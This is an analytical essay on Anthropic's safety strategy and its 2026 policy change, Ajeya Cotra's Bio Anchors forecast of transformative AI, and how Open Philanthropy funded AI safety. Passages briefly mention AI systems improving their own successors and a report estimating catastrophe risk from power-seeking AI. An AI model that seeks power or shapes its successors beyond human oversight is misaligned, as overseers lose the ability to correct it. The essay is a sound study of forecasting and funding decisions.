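The founders hoped that a successful company with high safety standards would press other companies to match them, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The main example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which set limits on training and releasing models according to how dangerous they were. Other companies then wrote similar policies. Anthropic also gained access to governments, and by July 2023 Amodei had met President Joe Biden, Vice President Kamala Harris and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. He advised officials to regulate for where AI would be in two years, because serious rules would take about that long to put in place. He could give that advice with more authority because his company trained advanced AI models itself.

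Some competitors think the motive is commercial. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, said Amodei believes AI is so frightening "that only they should do it". Amodei called this an outrageous lie and said it doesn't matter who wins a race to the top. Huang had a commercial motive too, because Nvidia was objecting to limits on chip exports to China that Amodei supported.

A more serious worry is that competition is changing Anthropic faster than Anthropic is influencing its competitors. In 2025 Anthropic considered taking investment from Gulf states, which it had earlier seemed eager to avoid. In an internal message that *Wired* obtained, Amodei wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. An OpenAI spokesperson told Big Technology that OpenAI's decisions about partnerships, releases and funding had become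 standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic".

### The argument in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In the original, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

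The change follows from the founding argument. If others will build powerful AI anyway, a careful company that stops while its rivals are level with it loses its influence and prevents very little. But the pledge to pause would have been the hardest part of the policy to keep, and so the part most worth persuading others to copy. Under the new condition, Anthropic is least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is also when companies have the most reason to cut corners. Critics had correctly predicted something like this.

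Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was nearly $4.5 billion in July 2025. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, citing one source. Make Tech Easier reports that a 2026 funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI's most recent valuation of $852 billion. The founders' belief that more compute would keep producing better and more valuable models has held up very well. The company's growth also gives it more influence and makes a voluntary pause much more expensive, because investors have put in money expecting growth to continue.

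In July 2025 Amodei told Big Technology that he warned about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down". In September 2026 his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate globally. He also wrote that AI systems improving their own successors "is starting to happen across the industry". In this case, a belief about how close self-improving AI was coincided with a change in what he asked for, and he stated both at the time.

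Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would make the same commitment on evaluators. This is good evidence for the race to the top. An academic could have written the same essay, but would have had no company to open to evaluators and no commitment for Altman to match. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less persuaded and implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

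Evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but their presence alone does not slow it down. Amodei's other two proposals need rivals and governments to act together, which the founding argument had treated as too unlikely to wait for. If companies can agree on a pace in 2026, it is harder to argue that powerful AI was always going to arrive as fast as anyone could build it. Anthropic's defenders can answer that such an agreement was impossible in 2021, when few people took the danger seriously and there was no obvious group of leading companies to make it. That may be true, but the founders' work on scaling is one reason there is now much less time to reach an agreement.

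## How did Open Philanthropy's compute-based forecast work, and where was it wrong?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, forecast when someone would first be able to afford to train transformative AI. Its median was about 2050. Cotra was right that compute would drive much of the progress after 2020, but she expected effective compute (compute adjusted for how well algorithms use it) to grow far more slowly than it has.

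Cotra wrote most of the report between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted it that September. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". She asked readers not to post the main graphics on Facebook or Twitter.

### Using the brain as a measure

Cotra asked in which year a developer might be able to afford the compute for a "transformative model", meaning a single AI model that would count as transformative AI once many copies of it were running. According to *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she focused on compute because it seemed the most likely bottleneck. Many deep learning methods were decades old and began to outperform other methods only when researchers had enough compute to run them. Compute is also easy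 to measure, whereas data and algorithms have no standard unit.

Ajeya Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI model with 2020 methods. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so she asked how much computation it took to "train" one. She called each of the several possible answers an anchor.

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a human brain does from birth to age 32, which Cotra estimated at about 10^27 FLOP. She raised this to 10^28, partly because human-made things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The lower figure also implied a good chance that AI trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, would already be transformative.

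The evolution anchor counts the computation of every animal since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much per second as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time. Her total was about 10^41 FLOP.

The three neural network anchors estimate what it would cost to train an artificial network as capable as a brain. Cotra treated a synapse, a connection between brain cells, as roughly equivalent to one parameter. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so GPT-3 was less than 1% of its size. According to Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, she assumed that a transformative model would have to be about ten times as large as the brain, in case artificial networks were less efficient. She then used the scaling laws to estimate how many data points a model of that size would need. The calculation was roughly

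training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points.

A second of experience is as much data as a person could take in during one second, or three to four words of ordinary text. The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. One second may be enough for a model that predicts the next word, but it could take months for one that runs a research project. Raising this number from one second to a thousand multiplies the compute needed for training by a thousand, and Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty. Karnofsky explained that it was hard to estimate because many long tasks consist of short ones, so a model that has learned only to write a good next sentence might still write a whole essay.

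The genome anchor uses the same calculation but assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and that each data point takes years of experience.

| Anchor | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
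| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None: all the anchors are much too low | – | 10% |

The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. His main criticism, in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of how the draft combined such different approaches.

### When could anyone pay for it?

Cotra then projected three trends from 2025 onwards. She assumed the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years until it was a million times cheaper. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. Karnofsky estimated that training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks would cost around a million trillion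 dollars at 2021 prices, far more than all the wealth in the world.

For each anchor, Cotra calculated the probability that somebody could afford the training by a given year, then averaged the results using her weights. She got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

Sources quote slightly different medians for what appears to be the same forecast. Cotra rounded 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) again gave about 2050, with a roughly 15% chance by 2036. Karnofsky reported a chance of about 50% by 2055. The essayist Scott Alexander used 2053 in his review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026).

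### Closing a gap of a trillion

A simplified calculation shows how much the forecast depends on the growth rate. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If each anchor is a single number, the cumulative weight in the table passes 50% at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The gap is between eleven and twelve orders of magnitude, and Alexander uses twelve, a factor of a trillion. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the gap closes in 12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

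| Growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Years to close the gap | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | Alexander's figure for what Cotra expected | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.6 times | Cotra's assumptions, but with algorithms improving threefold a year | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7 times | Epoch's data, as Alexander reports them | 12 | 2032 |

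The first row is the product of Cotra's growth factors for spending (1.41), compute per dollar (1.32) and algorithmic efficiency (1.32). Alexander's 3.6 may be a mistake, because he also gives it as Epoch's figure for the growth of raw compute alone. The lower figure fits Cotra's stated assumptions and her published median better.

That close fit is partly luck, because a constant growth rate leaves out both the burst of spending Cotra expected before 2025, which brings the date forward, and the later limits she expected on spending, prices and algorithms, which push it back. Treating the requirement as one number also hides the range of her anchors, which span thirteen orders of magnitude. Neither her model nor the simplified version allows for AI speeding up AI research, or for the time between being able to afford a model and building it. Cotra also said she had not tried to model outside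 events that might halt progress. A reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* objected that regulation could be one of these, and that a forecast that left it out would look poor if regulation delayed AI by 20 years.

### Cotra and Davidson bring the date forward

By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had originally pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She changed her forecast mainly because she now thought it would be enough to automate most of machine learning research, which would speed up all the remaining steps. A model for this narrower job could also be smaller, and could probably learn from shorter tasks.

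Cotra also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, equivalent to about two and a half years of growth at the rates she had assumed. She did not raise her estimate of how fast algorithms were improving, although a reader asked whether their efficiency was now doubling every year instead of every two and a half years.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a more elaborate model in which spending and technical progress respond to what AI can do, whereas Cotra had projected them as fixed trends. As AI becomes useful, it attracts more investment, and as it takes over research tasks, it improves chips and algorithms. Davidson's central estimate was that AI able to do every task in the economy would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected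 the step from 20% to 100% to take about three years, with AI becoming significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander says that adding this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043, while others put Davidson's original date at about 2040.

### Algorithmic progress

Cotra and Davidson both underestimated algorithmic progress. John Crox compared Davidson's model with Epoch's data in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), and Alexander used the comparison to assess Cotra's forecast as well. Her estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch estimated 200%, which means that the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year.

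Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, which found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 system, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on something so broad.

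Her adjustment explains only part of the error, because a halving every 16 months is still an efficiency gain of only about 70% a year. The larger problem was the choice of task. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the obvious improvements, while much more remained to be found on the harder tasks at the frontier.

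Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch's numbers. Crox describes two changes behind that date. Epoch's faster growth in compute and algorithms alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the estimate of how much compute AGI needs from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He judged that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in compute. Both changes together gave late 2028 in the interactive model, and the average across all his scenarios was 2030. Nobody had measured the 2.5%, and Crox called the lower compute requirement the more debatable of the two changes.

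Epoch's 200% is also uncertain. Epoch says it had few data points and could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes that efficiency improves exponentially, because many gains come from tuning a particular setup, which can go only so far, and others, such as RLHF, are not really gains in efficiency. The headline estimate of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* is far higher than Epoch's. It concerns how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an earlier model, and its data leave out proprietary models whose training compute outsiders can't estimate well. Cotra's 30% still looks too low, but nobody knows the true rate precisely enough to predict the arrival of AGI to within a few years.

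### Was the method sound?

Yudkowsky thought that Cotra's whole approach was invalid, whatever numbers she used. Brains and AI systems work differently, so he thought the computation in one reveals little about what the other will need. *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander's review of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, paraphrases him as saying that people kept making such estimates, that the estimates had never worked, and that two years before the end of the world somebody would publish another one showing that AGI was 30 years away. It paraphrases Open Philanthropy as replying that its method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years, so the predicted date does not simply recede.

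Yudkowsky also expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant. If deep learning needed until the 2050s, he thought, researchers would probably find something better first. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could by 1920, and no trend in the efficiency of earlier machines would have predicted that change.

Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended a more modest use of the method, which was to set bounds on timelines. The evolution anchor is the clearest example. Karnofsky considered it very conservative, since machine learning is much more efficient than natural selection, but it still gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that this mostly restates Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards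 cheaper computing, because if the trend continues for long enough, somebody can afford any amount of compute.

The method was less successful at setting a limit on how soon transformative AI could arrive. By early 2026 many forecasters had medians around 2030, but Cotra had given less than a 10% chance of arrival by then. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had pointed out that one cause was Cotra's use of single values for the rates at which prices would fall and algorithms would improve. Her final range of dates therefore did not reflect her uncertainty about those rates.

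In 2026 Scott Alexander partly defended the forecast on Astral Codex Ten, arguing that Cotra had been mostly right to expect smooth, measurable progress driven by compute. He thought the strange anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. He accepted that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI before 2050, but argued that Yudkowsky's reason has not come true so far, since faster progress came from deep learning itself.

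A published reply rejected this defence. It argued that multiplying rough guesses works when each is wrong by a factor of about two, because five such errors usually combine into less than a fivefold error. The method fails, it said, when one of the guesses has no connection to the answer. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes and has no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent. The reply took this as a sign that the reasoning behind the other anchors was unreliable too, and said that cancelling out a meaningless high number with a meaningless low one does not make the number in between reliable.

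The reply also disputed Alexander's claim that no new paradigm had appeared. Since 2024 developers have improved results by letting models use more compute to answer each question. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. This shift changes what Cotra was measuring, but it is a weaker example of a new paradigm than Yudkowsky's aeroplane. The newer models are still large neural networks that depend on huge amounts of compute, and using more of it on each answer soon becomes expensive.

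### What the data since 2020 support

The data most clearly support the criticism that Nostalgebraist made almost in passing, that Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers. His main criticism, about Moore's Law, has mattered much less because the price of compute fell roughly as she expected.

The evidence so far gives less support to the criticism that she ignored how AI could speed up AI research. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* defended her method as the least bad one available and blamed the forecast's late date mainly on this omission. But Epoch's faster rates come from years when AI had barely begun to speed up research, so the forecast would have been too late even if she had included this effect. The omission will matter more if developers are right that AI is starting to improve its successors.

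Nobody has built AGI and measured the compute it needs, so it is still unknown whether brains are a good guide to that amount. The same commenter singled out the weakest premise, that nature's designs outperform human ones by about the same margin in every field at any given time. The evidence for it was an eight-page document. The commenter wanted the comparison repeated with more examples and with machines from 1950 and 2000.

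Alexander argues that the length of tasks AI can now handle rules out the shortest anchor and makes the longest one unlikely. This is indirect evidence at best, because Cotra's horizons describe how much experience a model needs per training data point, and a model trained on short steps may be able to complete long tasks.

Errors in the anchors also shift the forecast by fewer years when compute grows quickly. If Crox is right that AGI needs about 5,000 times less compute than Davidson assumed, the forecast date moves by less than four years at Epoch's growth rate, but by more than nine at Cotra's. Alexander's view that the choice of anchor hardly matters is therefore more convincing with the corrected growth rate than with Cotra's.

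The method can also give very different dates depending on the parameters chosen. One reader recalled changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to a value he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. In a comment exchange at Astral Codex Ten, a critic asked whether a model with so many adjustable parts could have ended up, without anyone intending it, at a date that Cotra's colleagues would find respectable, but admitted having no proof. Cotra's treatment of algorithmic progress partly weakens this suspicion and partly supports it, since she published her assumption and its weaknesses but also chose to adjust the evidence towards a later date.

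Some later forecasters have kept the compute projections but replaced the brain comparisons with other evidence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute is needed to automate coding. Those measurements come from real systems, but forecasters still have to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer.

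## Did that forecast decide which AI safety work was funded?

Cotra's median forecast of 2050 probably decided few of Open Philanthropy's grants. The funder made AI safety a priority in 2016, four years before her report, because its leaders saw a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years. They also cited this possibility as a reason for their largest early grant, $30 million to OpenAI. Yudkowsky believes that long timelines determined how the money was spent, but people with inside knowledge of the funder have disputed this with him at length.

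### At least 10% within 20 years

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also give at least 10%, but highly confident only that it would give at least 1%. He wrote that AI would probably have been an Open Philanthropy focus area even without the 10% estimate, but that he needed the estimate to justify giving AI as high a priority as he was planning.

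Few statements from the time connect a timeline to a budget so directly. Karnofsky gave no median, and he would have had the same reason to act whether he thought the most likely date was 2040 or 2090.

He also set a fairly low bar for transformative AI. AI would qualify if it could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 at roughly the cost of human workers, or everything human scientists do to develop some other revolutionary technology. Sufficiently advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons could also count. AI could meet one of these conditions while still being worse than people at many things, so transformative AI was more likely than AGI to come early.

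Karnofsky found little help in the usual evidence on AI timelines. He thought experts had answered surveys off the top of their heads, and that those who chose to answer might be unusually enthusiastic about AI. He also looked at estimates of when an affordable computer would match the brain's processing power, but that date might already have passed, and he saw many reasons why it was a poor guide to what AI could do. Cotra later compared computers with the brain much more elaborately, but the 2016 decision did not depend on such a comparison.

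He relied more on long discussions with three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about recent progress and the remaining obstacles. All three were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He acknowledged that they were early in their careers and not a representative sample, and that relying on them was risky. Because he could not share most of these conversations, he did not expect to convince many readers.

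All three also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with three others, and it came out the following month. The advisers who persuaded Open Philanthropy that AI might come soon therefore also favoured research on existing machine learning systems, so it is hard to tell whether its later grants reflect their timelines or their research preferences.

### Yudkowsky's accusation

Yudkowsky wrote *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* in December 2025 to test a claim he had been making in private. He believed that bad reasoning had led Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists at Oxford, to timelines that were too long and estimates of catastrophic risk that were too low. He thought these beliefs had controlled funding, and that the organisations had promoted them over better ones.

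He gave two examples, Cotra's report and one by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy that put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky remembers Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the funder's view, and that he should expect views like these to determine MIRI's chances of getting money.

Yudkowsky said in advance that he would change his mind if he saw evidence from before ChatGPT that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had decided where substantial sums went, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Evidence that it had tolerated dissenters or invited them to speak would not be enough.

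He also gave Open Philanthropy no credit for estimating a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared the estimate to an announcement by an expert in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. While somebody else is urging passengers into the lifeboats, the expert says there is a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week. This sounds like a warning, but passengers would take it to mean that they can wait.

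### What the insiders remember

The fullest reply apparently came from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. He recalled that many of the staff had median timelines under 30 years and put the chance of ruin above 10%. Many also thought they could do more good in scenarios where AI came early and was hard to control, so they gave those scenarios extra attention. He had the impression that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at them. He admitted that he had given evidence for only some of this, citing Karnofsky's 2016 statement.

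Another commenter had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy funded, and conceded more to Yudkowsky. This researcher agreed that if one had to assign Open Philanthropy a single view around 2020, it was a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But the researcher doubted that this view much affected technical grants, reasoning that people nearly always prefer to act on the scenarios they can influence most.

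Cotra's numbers strengthen this argument that a small chance of early AI can outweigh a late median. She gave transformative AI about a 15% chance by 2036, and Karnofsky had needed only 10%. That lowers the break-even multiplier from nine to a little under six. Someone at Open Philanthropy who accepted all her numbers would have had at least as much reason to fund urgent work as Karnofsky had in 2016.

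The argument works much better for choosing between AI safety projects than for deciding how much to spend on them in total. A funder with a median forecast of 2050 and a 5% estimate of catastrophe can still choose the most urgent projects, but it may spend less on AI, and later, than a funder that expects disaster within 15 years. Yudkowsky's accusation is more plausible as a claim about total spending.

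He also argued that researchers adjust to their funders' opinions even when nobody asks them to. A funder who thinks the danger is distant and modest will tend to attract papers that suit that opinion, and he thought such papers did more harm than good. The Berkeley researcher remembered Open Philanthropy working to prevent this. A staff member once declined to share an opinion on some question, which the researcher found frustrating, because the staff member did not want grantees to adapt to the funder's opinions. The researcher also thought that the many people who deferred to Open Philanthropy did so more because of its reputation for careful thinking than because of its money.

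Yudkowsky's example of the problem was a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, who he said had given AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another commenter replied that the superforecasters had been far more sceptical about AI than Open Philanthropy was. Cotra's report had expected a training run costing $1 billion in 2025. Two years after the report, the superforecasters expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and that of 2030 to cost $100 million. If they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they would have guessed much higher. This answers Yudkowsky's example, but researchers who need another grant have more to lose by disagreeing with a funder than forecasters do.

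Yudkowsky also brought up a contest in which Open Philanthropy paid for essays that challenged its views on AI. He said all the prize money had gone to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. That is some evidence of which arguments the judges respected, but weaker evidence of which research Open Philanthropy supported, since the essays competed for prizes, not grants.

The commenters also argued about whether Open Philanthropy held back reports that pointed to shorter timelines. It published Tom Davidson's model, which gave an earlier date than Cotra's, about two months after ChatGPT came out, which could suggest that it had waited until short timelines were respectable. The Berkeley researcher thought two months was far too little time for a large bureaucracy to notice the change in mood, change its strategy and polish a long report. Someone who had done much of the engineering for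 the report remembered a working version in December 2021 and an almost finished one before ChatGPT. These accounts make deliberate suppression unlikely, but an unpublished report does not meet Yudkowsky's demand for money or publicity behind shorter timelines before ChatGPT.

Nearly all of this is recollection, much of it from people with ties to Open Philanthropy or its advisers, but these accounts conflict less than the argument suggests. MacAskill remembered that people close to the funder generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report, and another commenter said that advisers had insisted on keeping their short timelines confidential in 2018. If so, outsiders saw the report's long median but not the shorter timelines people held privately. Yudkowsky could then be right about the impression Open Philanthropy gave but wrong about how it chose its grants.

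### MIRI's grants

The grant records come from the time of the decisions, so they are better evidence than memories from 2025. They give these reasons for the size of the main grants to MIRI and OpenAI:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Main reasons given for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 for one year | Doubts about its research, and a wish to signal them accurately |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | OpenAI's likely importance if AI came within 20 years, and the value of a partnership |
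| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | One outstanding review, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million over two years | The combined judgment of a committee |
| February 2020 | MIRI | $7.70 million over two years | The combined judgment of a committee |

MIRI is a good test of Yudkowsky's claim because it took the danger more seriously than almost anyone. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but settled on $500,000. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano), seven computer science professors and a graduate student took part in the review. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's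 programme.

The funder concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It compared the five results, taken together, to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also doubted that the research would reduce risk much, and the advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

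So the possibility of early AI counted against MIRI. This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's account, in which the funder expected AI to come late and therefore neglected MIRI. A funder confident that AI was 50 years away would have had more reason to pay for general theory. The following spring, MIRI announced that it gave more weight to early AI and to systems resembling current machine learning.

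Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's unusually high estimate of the risk of catastrophic accidents as an argument for the grant, because it wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail. It was more worried about MIRI's undiplomatic style with outsiders, which it thought had made some mainstream researchers dismiss the alignment problem or avoid it for fear of association.

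One commenter in the 2025 discussion had heard a rumour that academics told Open Philanthropy that MIRI were cranks, and that the funder then wanted to be seen not to take MIRI seriously. Open Philanthropy did choose the size of its grant for the signal it would send. It thought it could justify any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the best way to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. This was the largest grant MIRI had ever received (MIRI, 2016).

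The next grant was much larger, and this time the stated reasons did not involve timelines. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, largely because a respected machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of what most of its advisers thought, but it now had stronger grounds for thinking MIRI's work had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other AI grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

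A committee set the size of Open Philanthropy's 2019 and 2020 grants to MIRI by combining its members' judgments. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), the funder's view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little. The 2020 grant was MIRI's largest yet, and MIRI (2020) calculated that, with the rest of the 2019 money, it would cover about 60% of its expected budget for the next two years. Cotra was writing her report when Open Philanthropy made this grant, so her long median did not stop the funder from paying more than half the costs of the best-known group with short timelines. The committee did not publish its members' individual reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether they considered timelines.

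The four MIRI grants come to about $14.6 million, which is less than half of what OpenAI received in one.

### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

The OpenAI grant provided $10 million a year for three years, 20 times as much per year as MIRI's first grant. According to the critical 2017 blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

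Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the size of its grant to OpenAI to surprise people and explained it partly by timelines. It argued that safety work would matter disproportionately if transformative AI arrived sooner than expected, within 20 years or perhaps less, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. The funder also thought that planning more than ten years ahead was very hard, so it preferred a close relationship with a leading laboratory to a bet on one line of research, because the relationship would help it react to whatever happened.

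Open Philanthropy considered its relationship with OpenAI more important than the money. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research and careful analysis of future policy problems.

This is the strongest recorded case of a timeline influencing a grant, because Open Philanthropy stated the reason at the time and spent heavily on it. But the grant has other possible explanations. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a wider partnership. Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy, and they shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

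Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties itself, and they do not show that its reasons were insincere. It named DeepMind as the only other organisation that clearly fitted its criteria, and the personal connections may help explain why it chose a partnership with OpenAI instead. They explain less well why it wanted to be close to a leading developer at all. The ties are still a concern because Karnofsky heard much of the case for AI arriving early from people who worked, or would soon work, at the laboratory he was now funding.

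The blog post offered a more cynical explanation, that OpenAI already had plenty of money and really gained Open Philanthropy's approval. Open Philanthropy agreed that its contribution was not the main point. It said it was comfortable giving so much partly because OpenAI had other large sources of money, so the grant would not make OpenAI too dependent on Open Philanthropy.

The grant contradicts Yudkowsky's claim that a 30-year median forecast controlled funding, but not his other complaint, that estimates of the chance of catastrophe were too low. Expecting AI soon gave Open Philanthropy a reason to work with an AI developer, but someone who also thought the developer would probably kill everyone might have refused to fund it. The estimate of risk may therefore have influenced this decision more than any disagreement about when AI would arrive.

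### Grants that take years to pay off

Most of the early technical grants were much smaller. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that much of its other work was meant to build a field that could respond to many possible futures, and that this was a higher priority than supporting any particular line of research. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, later recalled that a shortage of talent had held the organisation back at first, so it mainly funded training and new research centres.

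Open Philanthropy spent $2.3 million on the 2020 class of its AI Fellowship, which supports doctoral students. Berger recalls a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The programme was then a side project of some Stanford-affiliated students, and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and says that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security.

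These grants suggest that the funder expected to have time. A student who began a doctorate in 2020 would finish around 2025. That would leave little time to contribute if transformative AI arrives in 2026, but a decade if it arrives in 2036. Training people makes sense with either a 20-year horizon or a 30-year median, so we can't tell from such grants which belief guided the funder.

In November 2020, soon after Cotra's report, Open Philanthropy recommended $550,688 for research directly related to her subject, a project at MIT led by Neil Thompson on trends in AI and computing, according to a copy of the grant record on Longterm Wiki. It later supported Epoch AI, whose data showed that Cotra had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Funding work that could contradict the 2050 forecast suggests that Open Philanthropy was not trying to protect it.

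### Too slow by its own account

Yudkowsky's case looks stronger on how quickly Open Philanthropy spent its money. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (March 2025) wrote that the organization had committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, that this was too slow, and that it was now "playing catchup". About $25 million of that year's technical spending went to better tests of what AI agents can do, some of which governments and AI companies were already using.

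Berger gave two main reasons for the delay. The funder had struggled to hire senior people, including in a failed search for an outsider to run its technical programme. It had also been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants, and was then slow to recognise that better AI models were making technical research more productive. Berger also thought it had been too slow to hire staff for information security, such as protecting AI models from theft, although it had understood its importance early on.

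Berger did not mention a long timeline among these reasons. He said that timelines seemed to have shortened, and that it was still an open question whether to advise Good Ventures, the foundation that provided most of the money, to spend significantly faster. The answer depended partly on whether anyone could find enough good projects quickly.

A long timeline may still have had some influence, because Cotra managed the technical grants for a time. By 2022 her median was about 2040, and she left that job in 2024 to track AI progress and plan for transformative AI within the next few years. Nothing in Berger's account suggests that her forecast limited spending while she was in charge, but a median well over a decade away probably made some people at the funder feel less hurried.

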